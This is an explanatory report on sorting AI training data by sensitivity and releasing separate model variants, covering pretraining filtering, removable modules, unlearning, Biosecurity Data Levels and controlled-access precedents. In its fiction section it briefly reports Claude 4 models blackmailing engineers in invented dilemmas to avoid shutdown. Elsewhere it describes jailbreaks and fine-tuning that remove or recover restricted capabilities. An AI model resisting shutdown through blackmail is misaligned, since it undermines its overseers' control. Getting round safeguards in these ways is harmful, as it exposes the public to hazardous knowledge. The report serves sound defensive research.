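# Tiered training data and separate AI model releases by data sensitivity

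## What tiered training data and separate releases mean

Tiered training data is a proposal for handling the most sensitive material that AI models learn from. A developer would sort its training data by sensitivity, train several versions of a model on different classes of data, and give the versions trained on restricted classes only to vetted users. For example, the public would get a model that had not been trained on the technical literature on engineering viruses, while a vaccine laboratory could apply for one that had. AI companies currently use other methods. According to *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), they train models to refuse dangerous requests, use separate programs to screen inputs and outputs, and limit some models to vetted customers.

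### How models learn, and how people reach them

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called weights, store what the model has learned. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights until the network predicts that text well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then turns the network into a usable product. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it needs much less computing. Roughly speaking, a model gets its knowledge from pretraining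 and its behaviour, including its tendency to refuse some requests, from post-training.

People get access to a finished model in one of two ways. With an application programming interface, or API, the user sends requests to the developer's computers and never holds the weights. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, run them and retrain them. Carter and Butchello (2026) explain in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that an API lets the developer monitor how people use the model and keep its safeguards in place. A competent user who has the full model can remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model for a new purpose and share it, and the developer cannot get it back.

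The knowledge at issue is mostly dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the standard examples of virology, which helps researchers create vaccines but could also help someone design a pathogen, and cybersecurity, which people can use to patch a flaw or to exploit it.

A *data tier* is a class of training data grouped by sensitivity, with its own rules on which models may be trained on it. A *variant* is one of several versions of a model that a developer releases to different users. For instance, Evolutionary Scale offers its biological model ESM3 over an API and openly releases a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research. A variant's *capability profile* is the set of restricted subjects it can handle, such as virology but not cybersecurity. Each subject is either included or excluded, so n restricted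 subjects allow 2ⁿ profiles, which is 16 for four subjects and 1,024 for ten. No developer would want to serve all of them, but one that trains a separate model for each profile pays for another training run every time it adds one.

*Managed access* means letting only users who meet set criteria use a model or dataset, usually with monitoring. It does not require different training data. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through an API, and lets people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation download the weights. The proposal for tiered training data combines managed access with training separate models on different data.

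### Two cases

Suppose a developer wants to sell a capable general model without helping anyone build a biological weapon. Refusal training changes how the model responds to dangerous questions but leaves its knowledge of virology in the weights. An attacker can reach that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safeguards, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. The machine-learning researcher Kyle O'Brien argues in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help if it never learned the subject. He and his colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models from scratch on text with dual-use biology removed. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) took much the same approach with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

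*Pretraining data filtering*, which removes chosen material before pretraining, produces one model with one fixed set of abilities, so filtering out virology removes it for a biosecurity laboratory as well as for everyone else. The hazardous-knowledge variant is meant to restore that knowledge for the laboratory alone.

Fiction raises a different worry, about what a model might do of its own accord. In March 2025 the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict text about powerful AIs with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt such goals. Anthropic has since given a similar explanation for why its Claude 4 models, when placed in invented dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that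 where safety training had left gaps, the model fell back on expectations about AI behaviour that it had most likely picked up from science fiction.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence. It compared models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining text about AI, testing whether they chose a well-behaved or a misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the main set of questions. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. This supports the fiction case only in part, because the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about villainous AIs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stories. A third model, trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents about AIs behaving well, chose the misaligned action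 9% of the time. If adding good examples works better than removing bad ones, a developer may not need to withhold fiction from anybody. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports views ranging from researchers who basically dismiss the problem to Turner, who thinks it is likely to be a major issue.

Still, if a developer did leave such stories out of its general model, novelists, screenwriters and some safety researchers would have reason to want a fiction variant trained on them. Raemon, a commenter under TurnTrout's post, wants to use slightly superhuman AI to align much more powerful AI, and doubts that this can work unless the model engages directly with how AI goes wrong.

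### One virology question, four models

Developers have at least four ways to keep a subject from the public, and these can look alike from the outside. A question from *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) helps tell them apart: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? A vaccine designer might ask this, but so might someone who wants to modify a virus to escape the immune system and has broken that plainly harmful request into a series of mundane ones.

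A *data-based variant* differs from the other variants in its training data. Here the developer removed the virology papers before pretraining, so the public variant learned little about the topic and gives a vague or mistaken answer. Rephrasing the question doesn't help an attacker, because the missing details are not in the model. How vague the answer is depends on which texts the developer removed, since an immunology textbook left in the general tier would cover part of the topic. The developer trained the laboratory's variant separately with the papers included, so it answers in full.

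With a *removable module*, the developer gets close to the same result from a single training run. Roland and colleagues call their version gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. They add a small group of extra neurons to the network for each restricted subject. Virology text always updates the virology module, while the general weights often stay frozen, so the knowledge collects in the module. The model can answer the laboratory's antibody question with the module in place, but once the developer deletes the module, the model handles the question much as if it had never been trained on the papers. The developer's master copy still contains everything, and so would a stolen copy of it.

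A closely related design locks private knowledge rather than deleting it as GRAM does. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) pair one set of released weights with a secret key that rearranges about 5% of the parameters. In a test on 400 invented biographies, the rearranged model recalled every fact and the public version recalled none. The private knowledge is still in the file that anyone can download, so protecting it depends on keeping the key secret.

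A *safeguard-based variant* has the same weights as its siblings but different refusals, classifiers or monitoring. The model can answer the antibody question, and the safeguards determine whether a given user sees the answer. Developers can change these safeguards without retraining the whole model, which is a large part of their appeal. But the wording of the question doesn't show who is asking or why, so a classifier has to either block the vaccine designer or give the attacker part of what they need. Wybitul proposes checking the user's credentials whenever a model's output falls into a sensitive category, which would help the safeguards distinguish between users without changing the weights.

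The developer trained the fourth model on the virology papers along with everything else, then trained it further to remove its knowledge of the subject, a process called *unlearning*. At first, its answers may be as poor as the filtered model's. The difference appears under recovery fine-tuning, which is further training that restores a capability a variant was meant to lack. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned models of 800 million parameters on 512 text sequences from each forbidden subject, about half a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The unlearned model recovered nearly to the level of a model trained on everything, while the filtered and modular models resisted recovery well. So unlearning, at least by the method they tried, had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. They add that an attacker with much more data or computing power should expect to recover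 part of the capability even from a filtered model.

The data-based variant has the strongest claim to robustness. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models a "gold standard" for access control, but also prohibitively expensive. Wybitul grants that knowledge absent from a model is hard to extract, but thinks the approach is impractical because a provider might have to maintain dozens of variants.

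### The argument in six premises

The case for separate data-based variants can be set out as follows.

1. Developers can sort training data by the capability or disposition it confers.
2. A model that never learned from a tier lacks what that tier confers.
3. Developers can make several variants at bearable cost.
4. Developers can tell legitimate users from others.
5. What developers restrict stays restricted.
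6. Someone can require all this and check that it happens.

Therefore, developers should train model variants on different tiers of data and give the variants with restricted knowledge only to vetted users. Each premise is a matter of degree and may hold for virology but fail for fiction. The premises also fail in different ways, some much more damaging than others.

The scheme works only if developers can sort the data. A loose filter leaves in documents that teach the public variant virology, while a strict one also removes ordinary biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reasons to expect difficulty, including filtering errors, the many languages of the internet, and the fact that whether a document is harmful depends on context. Sorting data by the dispositions it might teach a model looks even harder. A virology paper can be identified by its subject, but it is unclear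 whether a novel about a treacherous computer would teach a model treachery, how people worry about it, or very little.

Even if the data is sorted correctly, the model could still piece the capability together from permitted material. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. The developer would then have done extra training runs and would still depend on refusals and classifiers. The fiction case is the more vulnerable of the two to this problem, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

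If separate variants proved too expensive, that would be a less serious failure. A developer that cannot afford sixteen variants might afford two, one general and one covering every restricted subject, though the second would give a virologist the cybersecurity knowledge as well. The developer could also use removable modules.

Vetting might fail instead, either because impostors get the restricted variant or because the checks are so demanding that honest researchers at poorly connected institutions give up. The public variant would still lack the sensitive knowledge, so a developer could withdraw the restricted variant and keep the public one. Vaccine laboratories would lose the benefit, but the protection would remain. Safeguard-based releases are also vulnerable to impostors, and they leave the developer with a weaker fallback because the public model still contains the knowledge.

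Restricted knowledge can also leak even when the decision about who should have it was sound. Someone may steal the weights, or train another model on the restricted variant's answers, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. If such leaks are routine, tiers only delay the spread of restricted knowledge, and their value depends on how long it takes before an unrestricted model can do the same things.

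Unless someone requires the scheme and checks compliance, it remains a voluntary policy of the companies that adopt it. A careful developer could make its own models safer, but it could not stop a competitor from training an open-weight model on the same virology data. Outsiders would also have trouble verifying the careful developer's claims, because public information about training data is limited and inconsistent. Questioning the finished model would not reliably show whether the data had been filtered out, because a model that never saw the data and one that was trained on it and then made to unlearn it can give the same poor answer about antibodies. An inspector would probably need to fine-tune the model or examine its training data to tell which one the company had released.

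## Sorting training data by sensitivity

Before a developer can sort its data, it has to decide what "sensitive" means. Data can be sensitive for at least four reasons. It may be hazardous, because it could help someone cause harm. It may be private, like a medical record. A company may own it and want to keep it from competitors. Or it may affect a model's conduct, which Turner fears is true of text about treacherous AIs.

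These worries apply to different kinds of data. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University contrasts a cancer patient's records with data on a dangerous virus. Hospitals repeatedly ask for consent before sharing the records, because a leak could hurt the patient. The virus data is much less protected, although its misuse could hurt everyone. She adds that pharmaceutical companies keep valuable data private and train their own models on it. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access for biological data, including data on crops and livestock, partly out of concern for national security and American competitiveness. A maize genome might be sensitive on those grounds even though it wouldn't help anyone start a pandemic.

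Different kinds of sensitive data also need different remedies. Removing names can make a medical record safer to share, but it doesn't make a table of viral mutations any less hazardous. A licence fee settles a dispute over ownership but doesn't reduce hazard. If a developer put everything on one scale from open to secret, a virologist cleared for the top tier would also get the patients' genomes. It would be better to label each file separately for privacy, hazard and ownership.

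Conduct is the hardest of these grounds to turn into a rule. Tice and colleagues wrote a keyword list by hand, with entries such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". They labelled 529 documents, counted 230 of them as discussion of misaligned AI, and aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. Their definition was broad enough to include depictions of any intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people, and the finished list also caught documents on ecology, software and military affairs. Such a list selects documents by subject, not by their effect on a model. *Deep Ignorance* offers a possible reason why filtering suits knowledge better than behaviour: precise scientific facts may come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge.

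### Biosecurity Data Levels

Researchers have drawn up detailed tiers for hazardous pathogen data. Pannu complains in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers have no expert guidance on which biological data is risky, so some guess and leave out viral data. She and her co-authors proposed a classification in February 2026. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argued for it in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in Science, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the levels.

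Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) run from BDL-0 to BDL-4 and rank data by what an AI system could learn from it. Each level adds security measures to those of the levels below. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond, so an experiment at biosafety level 3 doesn't necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

| Level | What an AI system could learn | Examples of data | Access | Security measures |
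|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Most biological data | Open | None required; monitoring optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei) | Viral genomes, protein sequences and protein structures | Managed access | Audit logs, download limits, risk scores, logs of intended use, alerts for unusual activity |
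| BDL-2 | Host range, crossover between species, survival in the environment and evasion of tests, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Binding to animal and human tissues; diagnostic data on variants | Identity accreditation | Adds hardware keys, watermarks and alerts shared across institutions |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Laboratory tests of these traits; results in animals; transmission rates linked to variants | Approval of the use | Adds secure research platforms, decoy records and checks on typing patterns |
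| BDL-4 | Transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion beyond that of known natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Sequences of variants with demonstrated enhancements; antibody-binding data | Pre-screening | Adds provenance records, facial recognition and misuse detection trained across institutions |

Suppose a laboratory studies a virus from a family that infects both animals and people. The genome would be classified as BDL-1. Measurements of which animals' tissues the virus binds to would be BDL-2, and measurements of how well it evades human immunity would be BDL-3. If the family could cause a pandemic and the laboratory found mutations that made the virus evade immunity better than any known natural strain, the data on those mutations would be BDL-4.

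Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the strictest controls would affect a few dozen laboratories at most, but nobody has counted. She also says that a developer who trains a model on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data should not release it publicly, since that would undo the protection. Data tiers are linked to model variants because a model needs at least as much protection as the data it was trained on.

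Some of the controls are far from ready. A watermark in a genetic sequence has to survive editing, which is difficult. Checking users by their typing patterns requires months of records for each user. Bloomfield and colleagues also want BDL-3 data processed in hardware that hides it even from system administrators, but concede that durable masking of this kind may be impossible.

The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American rules as too vague for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. But their own levels use the same phrase, covering data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They acknowledge that someone must still specify the virus families, data types and quantities at each level, and propose a Pathogen Data Board to do so. Classifying data by capability is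 harder than listing dangerous pathogens, a challenge that Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*.

The controls would apply only to newly created data. Nobody can recall a dataset from the open web, and anyone who has a copy can use it to fine-tune a model whose developer left it out of training. New data is easier to control because producing it takes a laboratory, money and expertise. According to the summary in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), the Science paper's main concern is new data that links a pathogen's genes to traits such as transmissibility. Biological AI tools will probably keep needing large datasets, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), so control over new data could matter for some time. But a developer training a model today would still have to sort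 decades of published virology for itself.

Bloomfield and colleagues place bare sequences at BDL-1 because they assume that functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus or its proteins do, contributes more to dangerous capabilities than sequences do. They reason that cells and organisms are so complex and noisy that a model could hardly predict how a virus spreads from its genome alone. They also cite evidence against this assumption. Several models predict viral fitness from sequences without functional data, such as the genome language models that Samuel King and colleagues used to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Bloomfield and colleagues say the levels will need revision if models can generalise this well from sequences.

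In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences alone, with nested exclusions that ranged from proteins of human-infecting viruses to all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. When they excluded only some virus families, performance fell mostly on those families, which supports the idea that a model needs data close to the capability it is learning. But larger unfiltered models were better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, even though they had seen no functional data in pretraining. This makes it risky to treat sequences as nearly harmless, although no benchmark yet shows how such predictions translate into danger.

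### Would tiers have slowed the COVID-19 response?

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the BDL proposal, applies it to early 2020. Researchers were then measuring how mutations in the coronavirus's spike protein affected binding to human cells and escape from antibodies. Much of that data might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

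Bloomfield and colleagues recommend expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak, when public health agencies need data in real time. According to the blog post, this exception would be hardest to use when it was most needed. Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome on January 10, 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to assess the virus without knowing how far it would spread, perhaps before its members had met.

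The objection is weaker for the genome than for the functional studies. A bare sequence would be BDL-1 data, so a vaccine designer would have needed an account but not a panel's permission. Pannu also points out that designing the vaccine was quick and that trials, regulation and distribution took far longer, though a delay at the start can still push back those later steps.

Her account points to another problem with the exception that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, which covers data on the pathogen causing the current outbreak. Designers knew to target the spike protein because of earlier research on SARS-CoV-1, the virus behind the SARS outbreak years before. As worded, the exception would leave restricted data on a pathogen's relatives behind the usual checks, just when laboratories new to the field needed it. Lifting restrictions is also irreversible in practice, because the functional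 data would still be on the web for anyone to train on after the outbreak ended. The exception therefore needs a trigger that works within days and a clear limit on what it releases, and Bloomfield and colleagues have yet to supply either.

### Labelling a web-scale corpus

Under the BDL proposal, researchers would classify a dataset before collecting it, but a developer with a copy of much of the web has no such labels. The main dataset for *Deep Ignorance* held about 410 million documents, far too many for people to read, so O'Brien and his colleagues automated the classification in two stages.

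The first stage used a keyword list. To make it, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology relevant to biological threats, then checked each term again, leaving 6,178. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In one version of the pipeline, the rest went to a classifier, a smaller model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents to judge the text in context. Running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

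Recall is the share of hazardous documents such a filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. The keyword list had 98% recall, but its precision was only 58% on scientific papers and 44% on a test set that included web pages. The classifier kept many of the harmless documents the list had flagged, but still discarded a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software code.

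The size of the restricted tier also depends on how suspicious a document must look before the classifier removes it. O'Brien and his colleagues deliberately set a low threshold, which removed about 5% of the documents used in the last stage of pretraining. With a much higher threshold, the filter removed 2%.

A filter that scores well on test examples can still fail on real training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways to identify weapons information for removal. They had no labelled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94,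 and in one variant added the larger model as a second check. On real training data, this two-step filter slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons instead of reducing it. They suggest that real documents differ from the invented ones, and that harm is hard to define in a short set of rules.

A developer can also label individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to reduce a model's medical ability while preserving its ability in biology. Their classifier reads the words on both sides of a token before labeling it, because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or to malicious software. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens harmed biology ability less than filtering whole documents.

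Token labels are still imperfect, and the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time. When Rathi and Radford added random errors to the labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything remotely suspicious, but this makes the model worse in all areas. Rathi and Radford also had help producing the labels from models much more capable than the ones they were training. A company building the world's most capable model wouldn't have that advantage.

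### When hazardous documents are rare

If hazardous text is rare enough, most of the text that even a very good classifier removes will be harmless. Suppose a corpus contains one billion documents, of which 2.5 million (0.25%) are hazardous, and a classifier catches 95% of the hazardous documents but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 2,375,000 hazardous documents and misses 125,000, but it also removes 9,975,000 harmless ones. Only about 19% of the 12.35 million documents it removes are hazardous.

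In general, if *p* is the share of documents that are hazardous, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

On a test set split evenly between hazardous and harmless documents, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%. On the real corpus, catching every hazardous document would raise precision only from 19% to 20%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 70%.

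If a filter for dangerous virology wrongly removes ten million harmless documents, or 1% of the corpus, many of them will come from nearby subjects. If the corpus had 20 million harmless biology documents and all the mistakes fell among them, the public model would lose half of its ordinary biology training data. Under the tiered proposal, the restricted model could still train on these documents, which is less wasteful than deleting them for everyone. But ordinary biologists might have to apply for the restricted model to get help with harmless work.

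The 125,000 missed documents would stay in the public tier. They matter more if a model needs little text to learn the subject, and Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous skills from a few missed examples.

### Combinations, textbooks and entangled knowledge

Some data is hazardous only in combination. One file might contain the genomes of several viral strains, while another records how easily each strain spreads. A model could learn little from either file alone about which mutations matter, but someone could match the two files by strain name. Bloomfield and colleagues partly address this by placing transmission rates linked to variants at BDL-3 and watching for users who combine datasets in unusual ways. A filter that checks one web document at a time would miss the connection, and checking every pair of documents is impractical because a billion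 documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. A model might similarly piece together knowledge of a restricted subject from passages that each seem too minor to flag.

Textbooks mix hazardous and harmless material. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk crosses the threshold, so one chapter on modifying viruses could remove an entire immunology textbook from the public model's training data. Token filtering could exclude just the chapter. The developer can leave the flagged words visible but not train the model to predict them, which keeps the surrounding text coherent but may still let the model learn something about them. Or the developer can replace them with a blank marker, which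 hides them completely but leaves gaps in the text.

Finer labels don't solve the problem of *entangled knowledge*, which a restricted subject and a permitted one both depend on, so removing it weakens a model in both. Gene therapies, for example, can use viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, so some knowledge of how to design a virus has a medical use. Another example, from Pannu, is a model that can design bacteriophages, which has a legitimate purpose but might be easy to repurpose for viruses that infect people.

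Rathi and Radford describe a related problem. Their classifier detects text about a subject, but the developer wants to remove text that makes the model better at dangerous tasks, and a document can do that without containing any forbidden knowledge. They and Chen et al. suggest directly measuring each document's influence on the dangerous capability. But if ordinary biochemistry turned out to be influential, this would only show that the model's useful and dangerous abilities depend on some of the same text. The developer would still have to choose between a safer model and a more useful one.

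Pannu would decide which data to restrict based on how directly it could lead to harm and how bad the harm could be. A model that generates genomes for pandemic viruses offers a fairly direct path to harm, even though testing the designs would take considerable laboratory work. A simulation of a human cell could also help an attacker, who might use it to test thousands of viral variants. But the attacker would need other models to generate the variants and more expertise to interpret the results. Pannu would therefore encourage work on simulated cells while restricting the data that enables a model to design dangerous viruses.

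## Biosafety levels and controlled-access data as precedents

Biologists have sorted dangerous organisms into levels for decades, and medical researchers routinely work with records that they may analyse but not pass on. The proposal for tiered training data borrows from both practices. It takes from biosafety levels the idea that precautions should increase with the hazard, and from controlled-access data a way for institutions to share sensitive material with outsiders. Neither system was designed for AI models, but the recent failures of controlled access are directly relevant to how restricted models might leak.

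### How laboratories choose a biosafety level

The standard American guide is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (sixth edition, 2020), from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Laboratory staff who follow it first assess how the organism infects people, how severe the disease is, how small a dose can cause infection, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. They then consider the procedure, since growing a virus in bulk or spinning it in a centrifuge can release far more of it into the air than examining a sealed slide. Based on both, they choose a biosafety level, add any precautions the job needs, and have biosafety specialists review the plan before work begins.

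The appropriate biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the organism, so laboratories can handle the same virus at different levels. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC allowed routine testing of patient samples at biosafety level 2 (BSL-2) but advised laboratories to grow the virus only at BSL-3.

| Level | Typical organisms | Practices and equipment | Facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Basic hygiene; work on an open bench | Ordinary laboratory with a sink for washing hands |
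| BSL-2 | Causes of human disease that pose a moderate hazard, such as salmonella | Staff trained to handle pathogens; ventilated safety cabinets for work that could splash or create aerosols | Restricted entry during work; self-closing doors; eyewash station |
| BSL-3 | Organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | All open handling inside safety cabinets; respirators where needed | Entry through two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inward and does not recirculate |
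| BSL-4 | Organisms that often kill and for which there is usually no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola virus | Sealed glove-box cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply; a shower on the way out | Separate building or isolated zone with its own air and waste treatment |

The manual is advisory, but other rules give it force. Institutions that take NIH money for certain genetic engineering work must have a biosafety committee review it. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise this arrangement because it leaves out private laboratories without NIH grants and relies heavily on institutions to police themselves. The Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins, is stricter. Laboratories must register, staff must pass a government background check, and federal inspectors visit.

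The World Health Organization (WHO) also organised its guidance around four levels until the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020). Every laboratory now starts from the same core requirements and adds "heightened control measures" if its risk assessment shows they are needed. A small amount of work with the most dangerous organisms needs maximum containment. WHO was concerned that people were choosing the level based on the organism alone, which could burden a laboratory with an expensive facility for a low-risk procedure and drew attention away from the competence of the staff.

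### Applying for data at NIH

Controlled access to research data developed to protect the people whose genomes and medical records scientists study. NIH runs or supports 28 repositories of human genomic data and restricts access to 21 of them, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A researcher who wants restricted data applies to a data access committee of NIH employees. The committee checks that the project fits what the participants agreed to, which might be research on a single disease. The researcher promises to use the data only for that project, keep it from unapproved people, not try to identify anyone, and report a breach within 24 hours. Approval lasts a year, after which the researcher must reapply.

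In fiscal year 2023, the committees handled about 47,200 requests and approved around 78% of them. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a decision can take months, that some scientists find the refusals arbitrary, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. They want any system for pathogen data to guarantee a response time and an appeal to a neutral party.

NIH gave GAO details of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite a database in a publication, which GAO does not regard as a security problem. The rest included seven cases of research outside the approved request, seven security breaches such as compromised servers, and three cases in which unapproved people got access. NIH imposed penalties for eight of the 40 violations.

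Forty violations in six years is a low count for a system of this size, but it is weak evidence that researchers follow the rules, because NIH doesn't routinely audit whether they encrypt the data or lock up their servers. It learns of problems from renewal forms, whistleblowers and researchers who report themselves, so the count would probably miss someone who stole data carefully.

NIH has also resorted to screening requests by country, a much cruder test than reviewing each project. In April 2024 it told its committees to reject all new requests from "countries of concern", a group that includes China. Researchers there had made about 7% of requests, and the committees had approved them at about the same rate as others. None of the 40 violations involved those countries. NIH's reasons included doubts about who some applicants were and the work needed to check them.

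GISAID, the main international database for influenza and coronavirus genomes, has much looser access requirements. According to Carter and Butchello, users must register with an institutional email address and agree to terms of use. No committee has to approve the project first. A binding agreement may be enough to reassure laboratories that others will credit them for the sequences they share, which is a large part of GISAID's purpose, but it would do little to stop a patient attacker who has a university email account.

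A draft policy from NIH (2025) sets roughly the same threshold. A repository that only required registration would not count as controlled access. It would have to review requests in advance, confirm who is asking, restrict sharing with countries of concern and meet a security standard.

### Keeping the data in one place

Once a researcher has downloaded a dataset, its owner depends on the researcher's promises. Trusted research environments are meant to avoid this by running the researcher's code where the data is held and releasing only checked results. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing patients' health records in England, is an unusually strict example. Researchers develop their code on dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and anyone can read a public log of the jobs.

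Operators of such platforms often follow the Five Safes, a framework that began at Britain's Office for National Statistics in 2003. UK Biobank (2026), which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, says it removes identifying details (safe data), approves only health research in the public interest (safe projects), vets researchers (safe people), requires data security by contract (safe settings) and reviews publications (safe outputs).

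In April 2026 an anonymous email alerted UK Biobank that somebody was offering its participants' data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. Its staff found three listings, one advertising records on all 500,000 participants. Two hospitals each said that someone not registered on the research project had used a registered colleague's account to export the data. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. It concedes that it relied heavily on the hospitals' own explanations and could verify little.

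UK Biobank had approved the projects, vetted the registered researchers and put contracts in place, and in 2024 it had blocked downloads of its original data files. But researchers still needed to export their results, and no system checked whether the exported files contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people behind all three listings altered the data before exporting it. Its review of publications came far too late to catch the exports.

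The older copies are a bigger problem. Before 2024, UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data. By June 2026, roughly 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed deleting it. Some researchers also leak data by accident when they upload participants' records along with the code that journals ask them to publish. An investigation in March 2026 found dozens of such leaks on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Next Web.

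Fixing the gap has disrupted honest users' work. UK Biobank shut its platform on April 23, ended analyses that were still running, and told more than 28,000 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. Students reported missed thesis deadlines. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, a notice for a December 16 event, still refers to a "staged reopening". UK Biobank estimates that checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is buying an automated system, due in 2027.

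All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health data from more than a million Americans, had much the same weakness. It keeps its data on a cloud platform and, according to GAO, gets automatic alerts when somebody moves a large amount of it. Yet DHInsights reports that government auditors were able to start a forbidden download by ticking a box to say they understood the policy. The software could not tell participants' records from harmless results. Madison Alder of the news site FedScoop reports that the audit also found that the organisation running the systems had rated them moderate risk, because NIH had never told it that genomic data has national security implications and belongs in the high-risk category.

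A trained AI model is also an output, and it is far harder to check than a table of averages because nobody can read through billions of weights looking for a patient's records. UK Biobank sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on its data to reproduce that data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore bar researchers from exporting the raw weights of any model they train on high-hazard data inside a trusted research environment. They admit that existing platforms have a track record in health research but not in large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters.

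### Whether a model inherits its data's restrictions

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model, including its parameters, as a "data derivative" if an approved user develops it with controlled-access human genomic data. The model therefore falls under the same agreement as the data.

Suppose a university team trains a model on cancer patients' genomes from an NIH repository. The team may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and it may not post the weights online. It must give up the model when the project closes, though it can apply to renew the project and keep working. The researchers also may not paste the genomes into a public chatbot, because NIH regards that as giving the data to an outsider.

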